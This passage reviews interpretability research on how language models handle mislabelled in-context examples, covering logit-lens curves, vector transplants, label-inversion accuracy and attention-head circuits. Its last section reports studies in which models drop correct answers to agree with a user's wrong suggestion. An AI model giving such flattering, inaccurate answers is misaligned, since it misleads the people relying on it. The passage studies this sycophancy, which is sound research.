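The SST-2 film reviews with "A" and "B" as labels test a simple relabelling explanation, in which the model learns a new name for each class and ignores what the names mean. "Well-rounded tribute" is originally labelled "A" and "Saw how bad this movie was" is labelled "B", and the false demonstrations swap these labels. If the explanation were right, the lens should give the same curves for these labels as for swapped "Positive" and "Negative". An early exit beat the last layer with both kinds of label, but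 it beat chance only with the meaningful words. Halawi and colleagues concluded that their results depend on whether the demonstration labels are true.

The test also shows that overthinking can occur even when the model has no prior knowledge of the right answer. In the false version of the A/B prompt, every favourable review is labelled "B", and nothing in English connects "A" with praise. A model that learned perfectly from these examples would answer "B" for every favourable review and score 0%, so a fall from 50% at an early layer to a lower accuracy at the last is a sign of successful learning. The decline is therefore weak evidence for the third premise by itself, and the argument has to depend on above-chance accuracy at the layers before the decline.

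The correct middle-layer answer appears only when the label words have a meaning, so it probably comes from associations learned in training, such as the one between a favourable review and the word "Positive". This favours the default account but is also consistent with the override account, since the model may have had no answer to override when the labels were A and B.

It also doesn't rule out a better version of the relabelling explanation. If a model first determines that a review is favourable and then selects the label, its intermediate state might resemble "Positive" in any prompt about sentiment, including one whose labels are letters. A lens that compares "A" with "B" would miss this. Testing for it would require comparing the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" at the middle layers on an A/B prompt, even though neither word is a permitted answer there.

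### Working out an answer before choosing the word

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, proposed this kind of two-step process, in which an inference function builds a representation of the answer and a verbalization function turns it into one of the labels in the prompt. They tested this by copying vectors between runs, without using a lens.

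One of their experiments uses pairs of sentences, and the model judges whether the second follows from the first. One prompt has the labels "true" and "false", and the model is about to answer "true". Another prompt has the same task with "cat" in place of "true" and "dog" in place of "false", and contains a different test question, to which the model would answer "dog". The researchers take the vector at the last position after some layer of the true/false run, insert it at the same place in the cat/dog run, and let the remaining layers finish. There are three informative outcomes:

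- "Dog" means that the inserted vector made no difference, so it did not yet contain a usable answer.
- "Cat" means that the vector contained the answer from the true/false run and that the later layers expressed it in the labels of the other prompt.
- "True" means that the vector was already committed to a particular word.

In Google's Gemma-7B, the output was mostly "dog" when the copy came from layers 1 to 17. For layers 18 to 20, the answer changed to "cat" in at least 70% of cases under nearly all label pairs, which met the threshold Tao and colleagues had set for adequate evidence. From layers 21 to 27, "true" gradually replaced "cat". They found similar patterns in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, and also with film reviews and news topics.

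The inserted vector might contain only a summary of the test question, in which case the later layers would have solved the task themselves. To check, the researchers gave the true/false run a different task on the same sentences, such as one about surface features of the wording. The other run had no examples of the new task, so it could produce the matching answer only if the inserted vector already contained it. The rate of matching answers rose well above the 50% expected by chance in all settings except one with Mistral. The results were less regular than with changed labels, and the researchers treat them as supporting evidence.

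The news experiment is the most relevant to lens readings. Some of the transplanted vectors led the model to produce words that were in neither set of labels, such as "science" or "technology" for articles in the "sci/tech" category and "politics" for articles labelled "world". A middle-layer representation of a topic apparently lies close to ordinary words for that topic. If the same holds for sentiment, a lens would decode "Positive" from the middle layers when the model reads a favourable review, whatever label the examples had taught. The second premise would then be true but too weak for the argument. Although the "Positive" direction feeds into the output, a component along it could be a by-product of representing the review and not a candidate answer.

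This is the strongest case for relabelling, but it has two weaknesses when applied to swapped labels. First, the label pairs that Tao and colleagues name for the sentence task include "yes" and "no", "good" and "bad", and "foo" and "bar". These all replace "true" and "false" with other words, and none exchanges the two. An exchange is harder because each word's old meaning conflicts with its new use. Second, they generally analysed only cases where the model's accuracy exceeded 70%, so relabelling had mostly succeeded. With permuted labels, GPT-J scores about as well as guessing, whereas a model that fully adopted the false rule would score close to 0% against the correct labels.

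An intervention could distinguish these accounts. In the invented logit-lens example used earlier, "Positive" leads by 2 points at layer 16, later layers add 3 points for "Negative", and "Negative" wins by 1. Suppose an experimenter removed only the component of the layer-16 vector that gives "Positive" its 2-point lead. If the later layers outweigh that answer, as in the override and default accounts, "Negative" should now win by 3. If they instead use the sentiment information in that component to produce a label, they would lose that information, and the lead of "Negative" should shrink.

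### How far eight examples can reverse a label

Relabelling requires the model to learn the reversed scheme. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters can't do this from a few examples. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. That figure is irrelevant because the rate counts predictions that equal both the true label and the inverted label, which always differ. Even a model that followed the inverted rule perfectly would score zero.

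The same study's accuracy figures are more informative, and they partly contradict its conclusion. In a two-label task, every usable answer that isn't the true label is the inverted one. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.5% on SST-2 after one inverted example, 83.4% after two, 66.4% after four and 37.4% after eight. With eight examples, it therefore followed the reversed rule in 62.6% of its usable answers. Accuracy with eight examples ranged across the eight models from this 37.4% to 81.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and two models scored below 50%. The study tested at most eight examples, and accuracy was still falling in most models at that point.

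The study's conclusion is better supported for tasks with more labels. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight inverted examples. The last column shows the share of answers that would match the inverted label if the model spread its errors evenly over the wrong labels.

| Dataset | Labels | True label | Inverted label | Another wrong label | Inverted label if errors were even |
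|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 43.9% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 18.7% |
| SNLI | 3 | 53.9% | 23.8% | 22.3% | 23.1% |
| MNLI | 3 | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% | 20.6% |

The model clearly prefers the inverted label only on MNLI. On the other two datasets, the false examples seem mostly to have confused it. Eight examples over four news topics average two per topic, which may be too few to learn a cycle of labels. With 40 examples, GPT-J picked the permuted label about twice as often as at the start. So the relabelling account fits long prompts and two-label tasks better than short prompts with many labels.

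Krishna Kumar also compared answers given with and without examples, and the results offer some support for the default account. On SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 92.5% of the time after eight correctly labelled examples. In 86.4% of all cases, it was right and gave the same answer as it did with no examples, so about 93% of its correct answers were its default answers. If the right sentiment can be decoded from a middle layer despite mislabelled examples, the simplest explanation is that it is this default answer.

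On QQP, a set of paired questions, the same share is only about a third (26.5 of 78.4 points), so the default can't supply most of the right answers there. But the model's accuracy with no examples was 40.6%, low enough on a two-label task to suggest a strong bias toward one label. The 2023 study's calibrated accuracy would correct for such a bias, so the default may contain more information than the 40.6% reflects.

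If the default account is right, then when the examples are false, the middle layers should be right mostly on inputs that the model already gets right in a zero-shot prompt. The averaged zero-shot curves in the 2023 paper can't test this prediction about individual inputs.

### The right class as an ingredient of the wrong answer

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) use examples such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar". They copied internal values between nearly identical prompts and switched attention heads off. They describe the process as a lookup in a memory inside the prompt.

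The residual stream at each label's position in the prompt already represents which label it is. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers add the class of the preceding sentence, such as "complaint". At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels of the matching examples. In Qwen3-4B, most of this comparing and copying happens in layers 21 to 29 of 36.

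Two experiments separate the stored class from the stored label. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt changes the answer by changing the stored labels, which the heads copy. Replacing one example's sentence with one of the opposite class changes the answer by changing the stored class, which the heads match against. In Qwen3-4B, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the new sentence's class at the last position. When Gao and Gao replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a sentence of the other class, the answer moved 40% as far as it did when they replaced the sentence itself.

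If a model handles swapped labels in this way, it must classify the examples and the new review correctly to give the false label. It matches a favourable review with the other favourable reviews, which are labelled "Negative". GPT-J's false answers also seem to depend on the right class. For the input "beet", a head of the kind that Halawi and colleagues removed attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", all labelled "sport" in the false examples. On this toy dataset, the five heads they removed raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for sets of five random heads.

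The third premise therefore misdescribes at least part of the process, because later layers use the right class to find the false label and don't simply erase the right class. This gives the strong sense of "knows" some support, at least when the false labels follow a rule, because the run must then contain the review's true class. It doesn't support the suggestion that the model recognises the examples as false. The same types of heads retrieve both meaningful words and the labels "foo" and "bar", which can't be true or false. Gao and Gao found a signal that turns the lookup on, but it indicates that some label has occurred more than once, which can happen whether the labels are true or false.

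### Two pulls on the final answer

Gao and Gao also measured how much a label's ordinary meaning affects the answer. They ran the same prompts with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and with the two words exchanged. For each prompt they calculated a margin, the log-probability of the label that the examples support minus that of the other label. The unit is the nat, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Write $R$ for the part of the margin that follows the examples and $P$ for the part that follows the meaning of the words. With natural labels the two work together, and with exchanged labels they oppose each other:

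$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P.$$

Half the sum of the two margins gives $R$, and half the difference gives $P$. The table shows the averages for four sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | $R$ (examples) | $P$ (word meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
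| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The 8-billion-parameter model favours the false label by 1.05 nats on average, or odds of nearly 3 to 1. By this calculation, the meaning of the words still contributes 2.85 nats to the right label at the output, and the examples contribute 3.90 nats to the false one. The examples outweigh the contribution from word meaning, but that contribution remains in the total and isn't replaced at some layer. The calculation assumes that each contribution is the same size in both kinds of prompt. If exchanged labels weaken the influence of word meaning, its real contribution in those prompts is smaller than $P$.

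The best support for the override account comes from heads that reduce the influence of word meaning. When Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time in the upper half of each model, some removals raised $P$. The summed effect of these heads was 1.7 nats in the smallest model, 2.1 and 3.6 in the next two, and 4.0 in the largest. Models with larger summed effects also had larger margins for exchanged labels. Larger models thus seem to follow reversed labels more readily partly because more of their late heads do this. But the pattern covers only four models from one family, and the effects of removing heads one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together.

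Gao and Gao write that the influence of word meaning enters through the late layers, which fits poorly with both the default and the override accounts. If so, the middle layers would contain no answer based on the meaning of "Positive" for the examples to displace, and the above-chance readings from GPT-J's middle layers would need another explanation.

Their evidence for this statement is thin. In one ablation, they removed the feed-forward blocks at the last position, except the late ones they had already identified. This caused a drop of 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with arbitrary symbols, so much of the advantage of meaningful words depends on the removed blocks, which presumably include the early and middle ones. When they removed late attention heads outside their circuit, $P$ rose by about 2 nats in all three models, so those heads were suppressing the effect of word meaning.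 Both results are compatible with a pull that arises earlier and that later layers pass on and restrain. Gao and Gao didn't decode the middle layers, so their results don't show whether a lens would have found the right label there.

### When a user states the wrong answer

A wrong opinion from the user is also misleading context, but it gives the model no examples to imitate and no rule to learn. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, researchers gave seven models multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, preceded by a sentence in which the user endorsed a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

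The researchers then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 1 to 10, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer gained strength in prompts without an opinion, while the user's answer gained strength in prompts with one, where the right answer never built up a strong lead at any layer. The researchers describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but in these curves the right answer failed to form. The model could answer many of the questions when nobody gave an opinion, but the lens shows no sign that it reached those answers when the prompt included one.

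Their score limits what "strong" can mean. For an option with logit $l_x$, it is

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The highest of the four options always gets 1 and the lowest gets 0, whether they differ by 0.01 or by 10. A score near the middle shows that an option isn't consistently at the top, but the score can't measure how large a preference is.

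The lens might also miss a right answer in this task because the model has to reply with a letter from A to D, and each letter is tied to an answer only by that one question. The A/B version of the film reviews had the same problem, and there too the lens found nothing above chance in the earlier layers. The model could have picked out the right option before linking it to its letter. The difference from the 2023 curves may therefore come from the labels as much as from the kind of misleading context. Testing film reviews with a user's wrong opinion and the labels "Positive" and "Negative" would separate these two explanations.

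Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tracked a similar conflict with tuned lenses, which they trained on general text for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT. They measured the logit of the model's answer without a hint minus the logit of the answer the hint favours. Without a hint, this difference was near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose sharply. With a hint from the user or from "a Stanford professor", the last layer favoured the suggested answer before the model had written anything. This better decoder gave the same general picture, with no early stage at which the model's own answer was clearly ahead. The model's answer without a hint may have been wrong, so the difference measures a change of answer, not necessarily a move away from the correct one.

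For multiple-choice and similar questions with a known answer, Feng and colleagues separated out the cases in which the model had been right. The table gives the share of questions on which four models switched to the user's suggestion, when answering directly and after writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Direct answer, originally right | Direct answer, originally wrong | With reasoning, originally right | With reasoning, originally wrong |
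|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.5% | 72.6% | 25.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3% | 53.8% | 8.2% | 20.0% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 13.4% | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 25.2% | 17.2% | 45.3% |

All four models abandoned right answers less often than wrong ones. This would be expected if the ability to answer a question came in degrees and weakly held answers were easier to displace. Written reasoning halved the rate at which Llama abandoned right answers and cut Qwen's rate by more than three quarters. These two models could still work out many of the answers despite the wrong suggestion, even though their direct answers had followed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, abandoned right answers about twice as often when it reasoned first.
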